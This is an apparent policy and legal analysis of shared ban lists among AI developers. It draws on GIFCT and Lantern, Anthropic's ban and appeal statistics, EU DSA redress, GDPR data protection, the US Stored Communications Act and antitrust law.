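Under GIFCT's system, users take their complaints to the platform that acted against them. Rasmussen (2021), writing as GIFCT's executive director in *HRIA Response Letter by Nick Rasmussen*, said that companies using the hash database must have an adequate appeals mechanism and that GIFCT was working on its capacity to provide a remedy when needed. GIFCT now describes a feedback tool that lets members dispute a hash, but no equivalent for users. *Updates to Our Human Rights Policy* commits GIFCT to assessing and reducing the effects of its tools on human rights, but doesn't give individual users a way to contest a hash.

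An appeal to the platform can work well for a video. The platform usually still has the file, so a moderator can watch it and see, for example, that it is a news report. The user doesn't need to know that a shared hash caused the removal.

GIFCT could in principle take complaints itself, since its own staff have taken over management of the database from the member companies (GIFCT, 2022). But the staff would often need the original video to judge a complaint, and the member that hashed the video may have deleted it.

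Lantern works in much the same way. Companies must tell users about violations, offer them an appeal, and have a way to withdraw signals that no longer belong in the programme. The Tech Coalition's reports for 2024 and 2025 don't describe any way for users to complain directly to the Coalition, and they don't give the number of appeals that users made to its members.

Letting anyone ask whether they are in Lantern would allow a child abuser to find out whether a company had noticed them, which is a decent reason not to permit it. A complaints office could avoid this by checking every request and sending everyone the same reply, whether or not it had found an entry. An innocent person's entry would then be corrected, but they would not receive an explanation.

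### How entries leave the lists

GIFCT says its members remove hashes for four reasons. A member may review its old hashes and find that some don't fit the taxonomy. Another member's feedback may prompt a second look. The meaning of the material may change, for instance when an extremist group adopts a piece of content or stops using it. The member may also no longer have the original file because its retention period has ended.

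The last reason applies whether or not the hash was right. Without the file, nobody can check the hash against the content, so there is a case for removing it. But removal is optional, so a member can keep a hash it can no longer justify.

GIFCT does not publish how many hashes members remove. It reports that members added about 123,500 hashes in 2025, and it gives the same figure for the database's growth that year. If both figures were exact, members would have removed almost nothing. It seems more likely that GIFCT used one figure for two slightly different things, but either way the public can't tell how often members correct a mistake.

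An outside review might have helped here. START, an American research consortium on terrorism, worked with GIFCT on recommendations for making the database more transparent and accurate, and GIFCT (2025) planned to carry them out that year. In its report for 2025, GIFCT still cites members' feedback as the main evidence of quality, although few hashes have received any.

Under Lantern's stricter rule, only the company that uploaded a signal can remove it. Companies removed 21,504 signals in 2024, either because they decided on review that the signals no longer served Lantern's purpose or because the signals had reached their maximum retention period. In 2025 they removed 44,210, made up of 24,905 hashes, 18,243 web addresses, 609 keywords and 453 account details, according to the Tech Coalition.

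Few account details were removed compared with the 59,702 that companies uploaded in 2024 and 2025 together. Perhaps nearly all were correct and still within their retention period, or perhaps companies rarely go back to check. The figures don't show which, because the Tech Coalition keeps only the date of each removal and the type of signal. This protects the person's privacy, but nobody can later count how many of the 453 removed signals were mistakes, or use the Coalition's records to find the companies that had acted on them.

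### When only one company corrects its mistake

Suppose the list follows Lantern's rules, and the tester appeals to B with the contract and convinces its reviewer to restore the account. B can record on the list that it disagrees with the entry but can't remove it, so developers C and D still receive A's accusation. If C has already banned the tester, B's decision doesn't lift that ban. A developer that joins next year may also find the entry, just as one new Lantern member searched its platform for matches with old signals.

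Only A can stop this, and A may not know that anything is wrong. The tester may not know that A is the source, since B might say only that the account broke its rules. Even if A withdraws the entry, C still has to notice and reopen its own decision. Lantern's rules require a company to notify the Tech Coalition when it removes a signal that does not belong in Lantern, but the published rules do not mention telling companies that have already used the signal.

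B may also have good reason not to press the matter, because it has solved its own customer's problem and arguing with a competitor about that competitor's evidence takes time. For credit-type files, the agency that holds the file must reinvestigate, and data protection law may let a person demand access to their data or its erasure. Neither GIFCT nor Lantern has a comparable procedure of its own.

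### What the human rights assessment of Lantern found

BSR identified this problem before Lantern's official launch. If several companies close a person's accounts because of one mistaken signal, the person must appeal to each company separately. BSR also warned that companies might penalise people without notice, or for conduct on another platform that they had not verified. A user might get too little explanation to appeal, or might win and then wait a long time for the company to delete the signal.

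BSR foresaw these risks but had not documented any cases. Still, most of them follow from how the programme works. For example, a company that never tells users about Lantern can't fully explain a ban that began with a Lantern signal.

BSR expected false accusations to fall more often on gay and transgender people, whom political opponents have accused of grooming children; on sex workers, who post more sexual material; and on speakers of languages that moderation software handles badly. A fair appeal matters more to these groups because they are more likely to be wrongly accused.

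A successful appeal can restore an account, but BSR classed a wrongful arrest or a lost job as harm that may be impossible to undo. AI developers already report users to outside bodies. Anthropic sent NCMEC 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026, and 12,614 of them came from hash matches. If a hash were wrong, lifting the user's ban would not by itself withdraw the report.

Several of BSR's 19 recommendations deal with errors:

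- The Tech Coalition should publish the number of unsubstantiated signals and the number of accounts that companies removed by mistake.
- It should set up regular quality checks, with a way to spot a member whose signals are less useful than others'.
- For high-risk signals, such as those containing personal details, it should consider requiring an expert's review or a checklist on whether sharing is necessary.
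- The database should automatically drop false signals, and signals that nobody has acted on, after a set time.

BSR also suggested looking into outside audits. The explanation under that recommendation is about viewers reporting content on Twitch and seems to belong to another assessment, so the Tech Coalition got little guidance on how an audit would work. None of the 19 recommendations would create a single appeal covering all the companies.

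The Tech Coalition replied that it had implemented nine of the recommendations and was pursuing or investigating the other ten. It grouped its plans by theme and did not say which nine it had implemented. By then it had retention limits and a process for reviewing signals against the inclusion rules, and it promised to keep exploring audits and access for researchers.

Some of this is now in place, such as the yearly compliance checks and the published number of removed signals. After later reviews of the payment companies' pilot and of AI-related signals, BSR also recommended that the Tech Coalition keep checking that applicants are willing and able to assess appeals carefully.

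The reports for 2024 and 2025 do not include the two error counts that BSR asked for. The Tech Coalition plans to collect results throughout the year and to record when a signal matches an account that a company had already acted against. Counting these matches would measure agreement between companies rather than errors.

### Redress under the EU Digital Services Act

In the European Union, users have some rights that don't depend on a consortium's rules. The Digital Services Act contains three that matter here:

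| Right | Who must provide it | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of reasons | Hosting services, which store information for their users | An explanation of the restriction, the facts behind it, the rule or law the company relied on, and how to challenge it |
| Internal complaint | Online platforms, which also spread users' information to the public, unless they are small firms | A free complaint for at least six months after the decision, which the company may not decide by automated means alone |
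| Out-of-court dispute settlement | The same online platforms | A decision by a certified independent body, usually free or cheap for the user but not binding |

Social networks clearly owe their users all three. AI chat services are harder to classify. A service that stores a customer's files and conversations looks like a hosting service, so it would have to give reasons. But private conversations do not reach the public, so the other two rights probably apply only to features that let users publish content, such as chats or small apps. Offering web search does not by itself give users these rights, because the Act attaches them to hosting services and platforms.

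Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) similarly says that some aspects of Claude.ai fall within the Act and others outside it. The report's overview mentions blocking web addresses through an outside search provider, but it does not list which features fall on each side. It is therefore doubtful whether a European customer could take an ordinary Claude ban to an independent body.

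The duty to give reasons might also not cover some bans based on a shared list. It applies to restrictions that a company imposes because information from the user is illegal or breaks its terms. If B bans the tester before they have typed anything, B could argue that it acted on information from A, not from the tester. A court might well reject that argument, because accepting it would deny an explanation to the people with the least chance to defend themselves. Even if the duty applied, B would have to explain the facts but might not have to name A.

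### What independent reviewers find

Appeals Centre Europe, a Dublin-based body, settles disputes of this kind about social media. Its *Transparency Report* (2025) covers November 2024 to August 2025. More than three-quarters of the centre's decisions overturned those of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok or YouTube, according to Tech Buzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes*.

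That figure combines two different results. In some cases the centre examined the content and disagreed with the platform. In others the platform never sent the content, so the centre ruled for the user by default. These default rulings do not show whether the platform's original decision was right.

The headline figure shouldn't be read as an error rate, because it includes defaults, and the number of defaults makes a large difference. Suppose 76 of 100 decisions favoured users, with two invented splits. If 20 of the 76 were defaults, the centre disagreed with the platform in 56 of the 80 cases it examined, or 70%. If 50 were defaults, it disagreed in 26 of 50, or 52%. Even the rate among examined cases wouldn't apply to all moderation, because people mostly bring disputes they think they can win.

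Even so, the defaults are a bad sign for a shared ban list. Courthouse News' *EU watchdog overturns social media giants in most user appeals* (2025) described platforms as often stonewalling when the centre asked them to correct a decision. In those disputes, the platform had made the decision itself and had usually seen the content. B would be less able to cooperate, because A holds the conversations behind the tester's ban and would not be a party to the dispute.

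### How often an AI developer reverses a ban

Anthropic publishes figures for bans and appeals every six months. The table runs from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026):

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Reversals per 100 appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2 |
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9 |
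| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3 |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6 |

Bans dipped in the first half of 2025, the period covered by Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025), then rose almost eightfold between late 2025 and early 2026. Appeals grew at about the same pace, but reversals grew about 25-fold, so an appeal was roughly three times as likely to succeed in the later period.

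Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more people, or its reviewers may have become more willing to overturn bans. It may also have started banning large groups of accounts for a new reason that caught more innocent customers. The published totals don't show which of these explanations is right. Some appeals concern bans from an earlier period, but that can't account for much of such a large change.

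The number of wrongful bans is hard to estimate. The 42,000 reversals are about 0.4% of the bans in early 2026. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, the number of wrongful bans would be about 1.2 million. The true number is probably much closer to 42,000, since somebody who has done nothing wrong has more reason to appeal than a spammer with 50 accounts. But some innocent people give up, and reviewers can reject a good appeal.

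To appeal, a customer must log in with the banned account and fill out a form, according to Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals*. If B used the same method but refused the tester at sign-up because of a shared list, the tester would have no account to log in with and could not reach the form.

### Bans that have nothing to do with danger

Most of those 11.4 million accounts probably did not belong to people planning anything harmful. Anthropic bans accounts for repeated breaches of its usage policy, for breaking its terms of service, and for signing up from a country it does not serve. It does not publish how many accounts it bans for each reason. For comparison, its study of malicious cyber activity examined 832 banned accounts from one year.

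A clearer example is Google's suspension, in early 2026, of users who had accessed its AI coding tool, Antigravity, through third-party tools. A company has commercial reasons to forbid this, since outside software can send far more requests than a person typing, and a subscription price may not cover the cost. A programmer who does it may be breaking the terms, but that gives another AI developer no reason to fear them.

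If a shared list recorded such a suspension simply as a breach of terms, a receiving member might take the programmer for a criminal. An appeal might not help, because Google could confirm that the programmer had used a forbidden tool and correctly uphold the suspension, leaving the entry to mislead its readers. Reviewers of an entry therefore have to ask whether the conduct belonged on the list, which is separate from whether the original company was entitled to ban the customer.

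The figures on reversals have the same weakness as a guide to a shared list. We can't tell from Anthropic's totals how often a developer would make mistakes if it listed only people it had investigated for serious misuse. It might make far fewer than one that bans millions of accounts, many of them presumably by automated means, or it might make more, because intent is harder to judge than location.

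### How far a mistake spreads

Suppose a shared list has 10,000 entries and 5% of them are wrong, so it accuses 500 innocent people. Five companies receive the list, and every listed person has an account with each of them. These numbers are invented.

If the five companies automatically adopt every entry, they impose 2,500 wrongful bans on top of the 500 the listing companies already made. If each company instead reviews the entries and catches 80% of the wrong ones, the additional wrongful bans fall to 500.

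How those 500 bans are spread depends on whether the reviewers make the same mistakes. If their mistakes are unrelated, about 336 of the innocent people lose at least one more account, and almost nobody loses all five. If all five reviewers read the same misleading summary from A and reach the same conclusion, 100 people lose every account and the other 400 lose none. The second outcome is worse for those 100, who have no alternative left, and it is the more likely one when A's summary is the only evidence.

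Review also takes staff time and would clear some guilty people. If five companies each checked 10,000 entries, they would carry out 50,000 reviews. At 15 minutes each, that is 12,500 hours, or about seven people working full time for a year. If reviewers wrongly cleared 10% of the correct entries, 4,750 accounts belonging to people who misuse models would stay open, while review would prevent 2,000 wrongful bans. That is probably a good trade when the people are spammers, but probably not when they are trying to make a biological weapon, because leaving those accounts open is much more dangerous.

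The 80% is also optimistic for a new customer who has not typed anything yet.

Appeals could in theory remove the remaining mistakes. Under automatic adoption, though, each innocent person must contest six bans, one at the company that listed them and five at the companies that copied the listing. If each appeal has a 60% chance of success and the results are independent, fewer than 5% of the 500 people, or about 23, would win all six. If a successful appeal to the listing company also made the other five lift their bans, about 300 people would be free of all six.

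That would still leave 200 people whose appeals the listing company had wrongly rejected. Some of them would have persuaded B, which has less reason to defend A's decision. Letting B delete A's entry would help them, but it would also let one careless company erase a correct warning about a dangerous person. As a compromise, B's reinstatement of a user could suspend the entry until A has reviewed the new evidence, with a deadline so that A could not ignore it.

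## Data protection: when a shared list holds personal data

GIFCT says its members share hashes of terrorist material without sharing any user data, which is broadly right. A member hashes the file itself, and GIFCT says the hash contains no link to the original platform or its users. If another member finds the same video on its platform, it identifies the uploader from its own records. GIFCT's claim may become harder to defend, because it planned discussions for 2026 on sharing other signals, including web addresses, and the address of a profile page can identify its owner.

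The Tech Coalition can't make the same claim about Lantern, because companies upload email addresses and usernames to it. By the end of 2023 they had uploaded 154,748 pieces of account information, about a fifth of all signals, according to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2023*. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as any information about a living person who can be identified, directly or indirectly, so a list of banned AI customers would consist almost entirely of personal data.

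### Hashed identifiers in law

Hashing every email address might not exempt a developer's list from these rules. The FTC considers data anonymous only if nobody can ever associate it with a person again, and a hashed address does not meet that test. In 2015 the agency brought a case against Nomi, a company that tracked shoppers through their phones' hardware addresses. Nomi hashed the addresses before storing them, but each hash could still be used to track one phone over time. The FTC mainly warns against deceptive claims, so a US developer that disclosed its sharing would be safer than one that called its list anonymous.

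EU law has a middle category, pseudonymised data, which a company can link to a person only by using extra information it keeps separately. The leading case began with the failure of the Spanish bank Banco Popular in 2017. The Single Resolution Board, the EU body that deals with failing banks, collected comments from former shareholders and creditors. It sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte in pseudonymised form, and several of the people complained that nobody had told them about the sharing.

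Pseudonymised data is not personal data for everyone in every case, according to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025). The case concerned pseudonymised comments that the EU's Single Resolution Board had sent to Deloitte. If Deloitte had no realistic way to identify the commenters, the comments might not be personal data for Deloitte. But the Board knew who the commenters were, so it had to tell them about the transfer beforehand, even if Deloitte could not identify them. The Court applied the data protection rules for EU institutions, which define personal data in the same way as the GDPR.

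If developer A sends developer B the hashed email address of a banned customer, the hash is personal data for A, which knows whose address it is. It is also personal data for B if it matches one of B's customers.

The ruling helps B most with entries that match none of its users, which B has no use for. B has a better argument that these entries are not personal data in its hands, at least if A used a keyed hash and B does not have the key. B may then have no realistic way to identify the people listed.

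The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, adopted draft guidelines on anonymous data in July 2026 and took comments until 30 October. Under the draft, information is anonymous if it does not relate to a person or if nobody can identify the person, according to Covington's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). The draft cites the Banco Popular ruling more than a dozen times, according to PPC Land's *EDPB replaces 2014 anonymity test with 3 part framework for ad data*, which describes the ruling as a test of what the recipient can do. That description is fair to B's position but leaves out A's duty to tell the customer.

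### Who is responsible for the list

If the banned customer lives in Rotterdam, the GDPR applies to A and B as long as they offer their services to people in the EU, even if both are in California.

A company that decides why and how to use personal data is a controller. If one developer emails another a warning, each is probably a separate controller for its own use of the data. If several developers agree on a shared purpose, shared grounds for listing and a shared database, they are probably joint controllers. Under Article 26, joint controllers must divide their duties in an agreement and make its main points available to the people on the list. A listed person can exercise their rights against any of them.

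This could help the penetration tester, who could complain to B about A's entry. It also makes membership riskier, because under Article 82 a controller that shares responsibility for unlawful processing may have to pay all of a person's damages and then recover the others' shares from them. B could avoid liability only by proving that it was not responsible in any way.

The body that runs the list might also be a joint controller, even if it never sees an entry. In a 2024 case about IAB Europe, an advertising trade association, the Court of Justice held that an industry body can be a joint controller if it sets binding rules for its members' use of data, even without access to the data.

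### The legitimate-interests test

Controllers need a legal basis for using personal data. The most plausible one is Article 6(1)(f), which allows processing that is necessary for a legitimate interest unless the person's own interests override it. Consent would not work, since an intruder would refuse or withdraw it.

A would first name the legitimate interest, which can be B's as well as its own. The GDPR's preamble gives fraud prevention and network security as examples. A would be safer describing the aim as keeping intruders off the developers' own services than as fighting crime in general. In a 2023 case involving Meta, the Court of Justice said that a private company could not, in principle, claim helping the police prevent and prosecute crime as its own legitimate interest, because that was unrelated to its business.

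A must then show that sharing names is necessary, meaning that no less intrusive method would work about as well. This could be the weakest part of the plan, because A can describe an attack technique without naming anyone, and there is little public evidence of how often banned customers reappear at another developer.

The developers could collect that evidence first. With one form of private set intersection, two companies can learn how many identifiers their lists share without learning which ones. Suppose company A has banned 1,000 people for serious misuse, and the count shows that 20 of them have accounts with company B. That overlap would support the case for sharing, but giving B a readable list would also expose the other 980 people to B for no present benefit. A regulator would probably ask why A did not use a method that revealed only the 20.

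Last, A has to weigh the benefit against the harm to the people it lists. Someone who has stolen passwords has a weak claim to secrecy, but the claim is stronger for a tester who might lose tools they need for work, or a customer whose only violation was signing up from an unsupported country. Narrow grounds for listing, expiry dates and a working appeal would help A's case. The customer can also object under Article 21, and A must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue.

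A's existing privacy policy may also be an obstacle. A collected the email address to run an account, and warning a competitor is a different purpose. The new purpose must be compatible with the original one, and customers need to know about it. When BSR assessed Lantern, it found that some companies' lawyers had advised against taking part because sharing personal data might conflict with the companies' privacy policies. A developer could rewrite its policy, but the new version would not clearly cover people already banned under the old one.

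### Accusations of crime

Under Article 10, a company may process data about criminal convictions and offences only under the control of an official authority, or if EU or national law authorises the processing and provides suitable safeguards. This applies even if the company has a convincing legitimate interest.

It is unclear whether an entry for "suspected network intrusion" falls under Article 10, because A's customer has not been convicted. In a 2019 case against the French data protection authority, the CNIL, the Court of Justice held that information about criminal proceedings counts even if they do not end in a conviction. It did not decide whether a private company's own suspicion counts. A could describe the ban as a breach of its terms of service, but a regulator could disregard that description if the entry plainly described a crime, and a vaguer label would give B less information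 about the danger.

National laws differ on this point. The Netherlands, which has one of the clearest systems, applies the restrictions to well-founded suspicions as well as convictions. A company may keep such data to protect itself against offences, but it generally needs a permit from the Dutch data protection authority to share the data with companies outside its group. The applicants must show that the other companies have a weighty interest and that the safeguards are adequate. Dutch banks and insurers run a shared warning register under a protocol that the authority has approved, and an entry can last up to eight years. A and B would probably need a similar permit before sharing an accusation about the customer in Rotterdam.

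In 2022 the Dutch authority fined the country's tax administration €3.7 million over a register of suspected fraud that covered about 270,000 people. The administration had no legal basis for the register, some of the information was wrong or out of date, and it kept entries too long. This was a government list, so the case is not a direct precedent for AI developers, but they could make the same mistakes.

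France appears to be stricter about private lists of suspected offenders. French law generally lets a company process data about offences to bring or defend its own legal claims, but it contains no general permission to pool accusations. In 2004 the Constitutional Council struck down a provision that would have let companies that were victims of offences keep such records to fight fraud. Among other objections, it said the text did not settle how far companies could share the data, or whether they could list people merely for fear that they might commit an offence.

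French companies can more easily share records of broken contracts. Phone companies, for example, have long pooled details of customers with unpaid bills in a file called Préventel. A list of people who broke an AI developer's terms might be treated the same way, but a list of suspected hackers probably would not.

Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. Its Data Protection Act 2018 specifically permits using personal data to prevent unlawful acts and sharing it through anti-fraud organisations, which gives Cifas, the British fraud database, stronger legal grounds than a new AI list would have in France. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a company using personal data to prevent or detect crime can also skip the balancing part of the legitimate-interests test, but it must still show that the use is necessary.

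One list for all of Europe would therefore have to satisfy several sets of rules. The developers could leave out customers in countries where they had no permission, but intruders could then claim to live there.

### Telling the person

B received the accusation from A, not from the customer, so Article 14 applies. B must normally tell the customer within a month that it holds the data, what the data will be used for and where it came from. This goes further than the duty to give reasons under the Digital Services Act, which might not require B to name A.

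B does not have to notify a person if doing so would prevent or seriously impair the purpose of processing the data. This exception could cover an active investigation, because a warning might prompt an intruder to delete evidence or change accounts. Never notifying anyone on the list would be harder to justify. Once B has refused a customer, that person already knows something is wrong, so B gains less by hiding the source. Even where the exception applies, B must protect the person's interests in other ways, for example by publishing a general description of the list.

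A has its own duty to tell customers which companies, or at least which kinds of company, may receive their data. Under the Banco Popular ruling, it can't avoid this duty by hashing the addresses first.

### Access, correction and erasure

The tester could ask either developer for a copy of the entry, and the developer would normally have a month to answer. In a 2023 case about the Austrian postal service, the Court of Justice held that a person can usually demand the names of those who received their data, not just the categories of recipient. So A would have to name every developer that received its warning. It could withhold details that would harm other people, and national law may allow further restrictions to protect investigations.

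After seeing the entry, the tester could send A the contract that authorised the work. Under Article 18, a person who disputes the accuracy of data can require a company to stop using it, with some exceptions, while the company checks the data. An intruder could make the same request to gain a few days of access, so the developers would need to check quickly.

If A then corrected or deleted the entry, Article 19 would require it to inform each recipient unless that was impossible or took disproportionate effort. The list's operator would therefore need to log which members had received each entry and keep the log until those members had heard about the correction.

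A might reply that its entry was accurate because it did ban the tester for suspected intrusion. This argument is weaker under the GDPR than it may be in some US courts under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, because the Court of Justice has said that accuracy depends on the purpose of the data. The purpose here is to warn B about people who misuse models, so an entry that is literally true but misleads B about whether the tester did so would probably be inaccurate.

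### Automated decisions

Article 22 limits fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. The developers would have to show either that a ban was not that serious or that a human really made the decision. Losing a chatbot used for recipes probably isn't serious enough, but losing a programming tool that someone needs for work might be.

A decision may count as automated even if a person gives the final approval. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily. If software at A generated entries and other developers routinely followed them, A's listing could fall under Article 22 even before B acted on it. The same year, an Amsterdam appeals court found that human involvement in some of Uber's decisions to remove drivers for suspected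 fraud was little more than symbolic. Review at B would be similarly symbolic if the reviewer saw only the words "network intrusion" before clicking "confirm".

The reviewer needs evidence to make a real decision. But the GDPR also requires companies to share no more personal data than necessary, and BSR warned that Lantern's members might share larger amounts of private communications to give their signals context. A could reduce this conflict by keeping the conversations and answering questions only when B finds a match. B would then see evidence only about its own customers.

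### Impact assessment and transfers abroad

Before launching the list, the developers would need a data protection impact assessment, a written study of the risks to people and the measures to reduce them. The Dutch authority's list of activities that require one includes blacklists that companies share. The CNIL's equivalent list covers pooled records of broken contracts that could lead a company to exclude someone. If the assessment found high risks that the developers could not reduce, they would have to consult the regulator before starting. The developers would struggle to write a convincing assessment without an estimate of how many entries would be wrong, and no AI developer appears to have published such an estimate for this kind of ban.

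If the customer's entry goes from Rotterdam to a server in the United States, A also needs a legal route for the transfer. American companies can join the EU–US Data Privacy Framework, which the European Commission has approved as adequate protection. The EU's General Court upheld that approval in September 2025, and the French politician who had challenged it appealed. Other companies usually rely on standard contract terms and must check whether local surveillance laws would make those terms ineffective.

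Sharing personal data lawfully would be much harder if the list had a Chinese member such as DeepSeek. In 2025 the Irish regulator fined TikTok €530 million, partly because the company had not shown that European users' data had protection equivalent to the EU's when staff in China accessed it. A shared ban list could include accusations of crime, which are more sensitive than most of the data TikTok holds.

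### What the EU has changed so far

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR and other laws to reduce companies' costs (Rijo 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). The Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data so that information would not count as personal for a company that could not reasonably identify the person. It also proposed changes to the rules on access requests and automated decisions.

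On 21 October 2026, the member states agreed a negotiating position that would keep the existing definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymisation, according to White in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. They still had to negotiate with the European Parliament, so the current GDPR rules continue to apply. Even the Commission's narrower definition would have helped B little, because B can identify every customer it matches.

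A separate, temporary EU law exempted messaging services from the usual confidentiality rules so that they could scan private messages for child abuse. Lawmakers extended it once, to 3 April 2026, and the Commission later proposed a further extension to April 2028. Without that further extension, services lost the exemption in April 2026. The exemption would not authorise a ban list, because it covers only child sexual abuse and only services that carry messages between people. It probably does not cover conversations with a chatbot.

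### US limits on sharing conversations

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR, although some states have privacy laws. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts what certain online services may disclose, and it treats account details very differently from message content.

| What A wants to disclose | To developer B | To a US government agency |
|---|---|---|
| Account details, such as name, email address and payment method | The Act allows it | A generally needs a subpoena or other legal process, the customer's consent or an emergency |
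| Content that the Act covers | A needs an exception, such as the user's consent | A generally needs a warrant or an exception, such as an emergency |

The web infrastructure company Cloudflare applies the same distinction to government requests. Its *Transparency Report H2 2025* lists names, email addresses, payment details and login times as basic subscriber data, which Cloudflare releases only after valid legal process or in an emergency.

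US courts do not appear to have settled whether the Act covers prompts and a model's answers. It applies to services that let people send messages and services that store or process data for customers, and a chatbot fits neither description neatly. If a chatbot is a messaging service, A is arguably the recipient of the user's messages, and the Act lets a provider disclose a message with the recipient's consent.

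A may more naturally be described as processing data for the customer, but the Act protects such content only if the provider holds it solely to store or process it and has no permission to access it for other services. Many consumer terms let a developer use conversations to improve its models, which may take those conversations outside the Act. A California appeals court accepted a similar argument about Snap and Meta in 2024, though the state's Supreme Court agreed to review that ruling. A business customer whose contract forbids the developer from using conversations to improve its models would have a better claim to protection.

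A could reduce the uncertainty by asking users to agree in its terms that it may share conversations with other developers when it investigates serious misuse. It could also rely on the exception for protecting a provider's own rights and property, but that exception fits poorly when B is the company in danger. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act may also permit A to share some technical details of an attack.

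Under the Stored Communications Act, A can clearly give B the customer's name and email address, but it may not be allowed to share the conversations that explain the ban. A written summary might avoid this problem, although one that closely follows the conversations could still reveal their content.

### Lantern's safeguards

Lantern is the closest working example of how companies can handle such data. The Tech Coalition reaffirmed in 2024, after legal and data-risk assessments, that Lantern covers only online child sexual exploitation, and it began to favour smaller, better-checked uploads over bulk ones. A narrow purpose makes the balancing test easier to pass. AI misuse ranges from phishing to weapons work, so developers would probably need separate rules for each kind.

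In 2023 Lantern also barred data including passport and social security numbers, information about work or education, and sensitive personal characteristics. A ban list with the same rule could not use identity document numbers, which are the hardest identifiers for a banned person to replace. Lantern then also excluded information about children and teenagers, apart from hashes of abuse material. By 2025 the Tech Coalition had rules for sharing signals about minors who commit abuse. There are good reasons for that change, but it shows that such limits can change within two years.

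Lantern has a maximum retention period, but the Tech Coalition's transparency report for 2023 gives only the factors behind it. These include the sensitivity of the data, the risk of removing the data too early and whether the programme could achieve its purpose without it. Mastercard publishes how long its entries last, but a person listed in Lantern can't tell from these factors when their entry will expire.

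Companies must restrict access to dedicated staff, who have had to use two-factor authentication since 2024. BSR also advised the Tech Coalition to prevent members from downloading every signal at once, so that no member could pass the whole database to a government. That limit would make automatic matching harder, because matching is simplest when a company has its own copy of the list. An AI list could instead let members submit keyed hashes and receive only the matches.

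Members promise not to accept signals from governments, to challenge attempts at access, and to report any request within 14 days. The Tech Coalition followed up with the three participants that reported requests in 2024, but its report does not name the countries involved or say whether any company handed over data.

An AI developer may promise its users more than this. Anthropic tells people when a government asks for their data, unless the law forbids it or there is an emergency. A shared list could undermine that promise, because an agency could ask B for A's entry instead. B might hold only a hash of the person's email address and so have no way to contact them.

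## Competition law and liability when rivals act on the same list

Data protection law limits what developer A may tell developer B about a customer. Competition law deals more with what the two companies do afterwards, because they are rivals and a customer whom both refuse has fewer alternatives.

### Sharing facts and agreeing to refuse

A company in the United States can usually choose its customers, but Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. If B reads A's warning about the penetration tester, looks into it and turns the tester away, B has made its own decision. If A and B have promised to refuse anyone the other bans, they have made an agreement that lawyers call a group boycott, even though the tester loses both accounts in either case.

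Such an agreement can be illegal even if companies never write it down. In *Eastern States Retail Lumber Dealers' Association v. United States* (1914), lumber retailers circulated the names of wholesalers who sold directly to consumers. Nobody had promised to stop buying from those wholesalers, but the Supreme Court still found an illegal conspiracy because the obvious purpose was to make retailers stop.

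Eleven years later the Court allowed a similar exchange. In *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925), cement makers compared details of building contracts to catch contractors who ordered more cement than a job needed. They also shared the names of customers with overdue debts. The Court accepted that the companies could share facts to prevent fraud, and the government had not shown that they agreed on how to treat anyone named.

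A list of intruders is closer to the cement makers' list, because it protects members against crime rather than competition. Members would still have to decide separately whether to refuse someone on it. Refusing the same person isn't enough to prove an agreement, because each developer may have had a good reason of its own. But a rule that members must enforce one another's bans would be an agreement, and pressure on a member that accepted a listed customer would be strong evidence of one. Automatically refusing everyone on the list is harder to classify. Each developer could say it chose that setting alone, but none could show that it had considered the tester's case.

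### Expulsion without a hearing

The leading US case on procedure involved Northwest Wholesale Stationers, a purchasing cooperative of about 100 office-supply retailers that paid its members a yearly rebate. In 1978 the members voted to expel one of them, Pacific Stationery, without notice, explanation or a hearing. Pacific, which had received about $10,000 in rebates that year, sued.

An appeals court held that the lack of any procedure made the expulsion automatically illegal. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in 1985, explaining that antitrust law doesn't itself require joint bodies to hold hearings, and that if a boycott is illegal, "no amount of procedural protection would save it". A court should not presume that an expulsion harms competition unless the cooperative has market power or exclusive access to something its competitors need. Without either, the court has to weigh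 the expulsion's actual effects, an approach known as the rule of reason.

A good appeals process would therefore help the tester but would not protect the developers from an antitrust claim. Procedure mattered more in the earlier case *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), where the exchange made its members cut their private telephone wires to a non-member broker without telling the broker why. Federal law let the exchange regulate its members, but the Court held that this power did not allow it to treat people unfairly. If Congress allowed AI developers to exclude people jointly, courts might expect the developers to provide notice and a hearing.

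Developers also have more market power than a group of stationers. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) cites an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that Anthropic had 40% of spending on access to models through programming interfaces, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Pacific lost only the rebate and could still buy from Northwest at the ordinary price, but a customer refused by all three developers would lose the suppliers of 88% of the market, by that estimate.

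Even so, a court would probably weigh the ban list's effects instead of condemning it automatically. Most boycotts that courts have condemned automatically were aimed at competitors, and the tester doesn't compete with A or B. Under that approach, the tester would have to prove harm to competition as a whole, which is difficult for one person.

The developers would have to justify the list, and citing safety might not be enough. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap work could make buildings dangerous. The Supreme Court rejected this defense because it treated competition itself as the danger. Developers would do better to argue that the list lets them offer honest customers more capable models with fewer checks.

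Federal antitrust law triples a successful plaintiff's damages, so the tester could win $120,000 for $40,000 of lost work. The tester could collect all of it from B, and B would have no right to recover A's share, although it would have that right under the GDPR.

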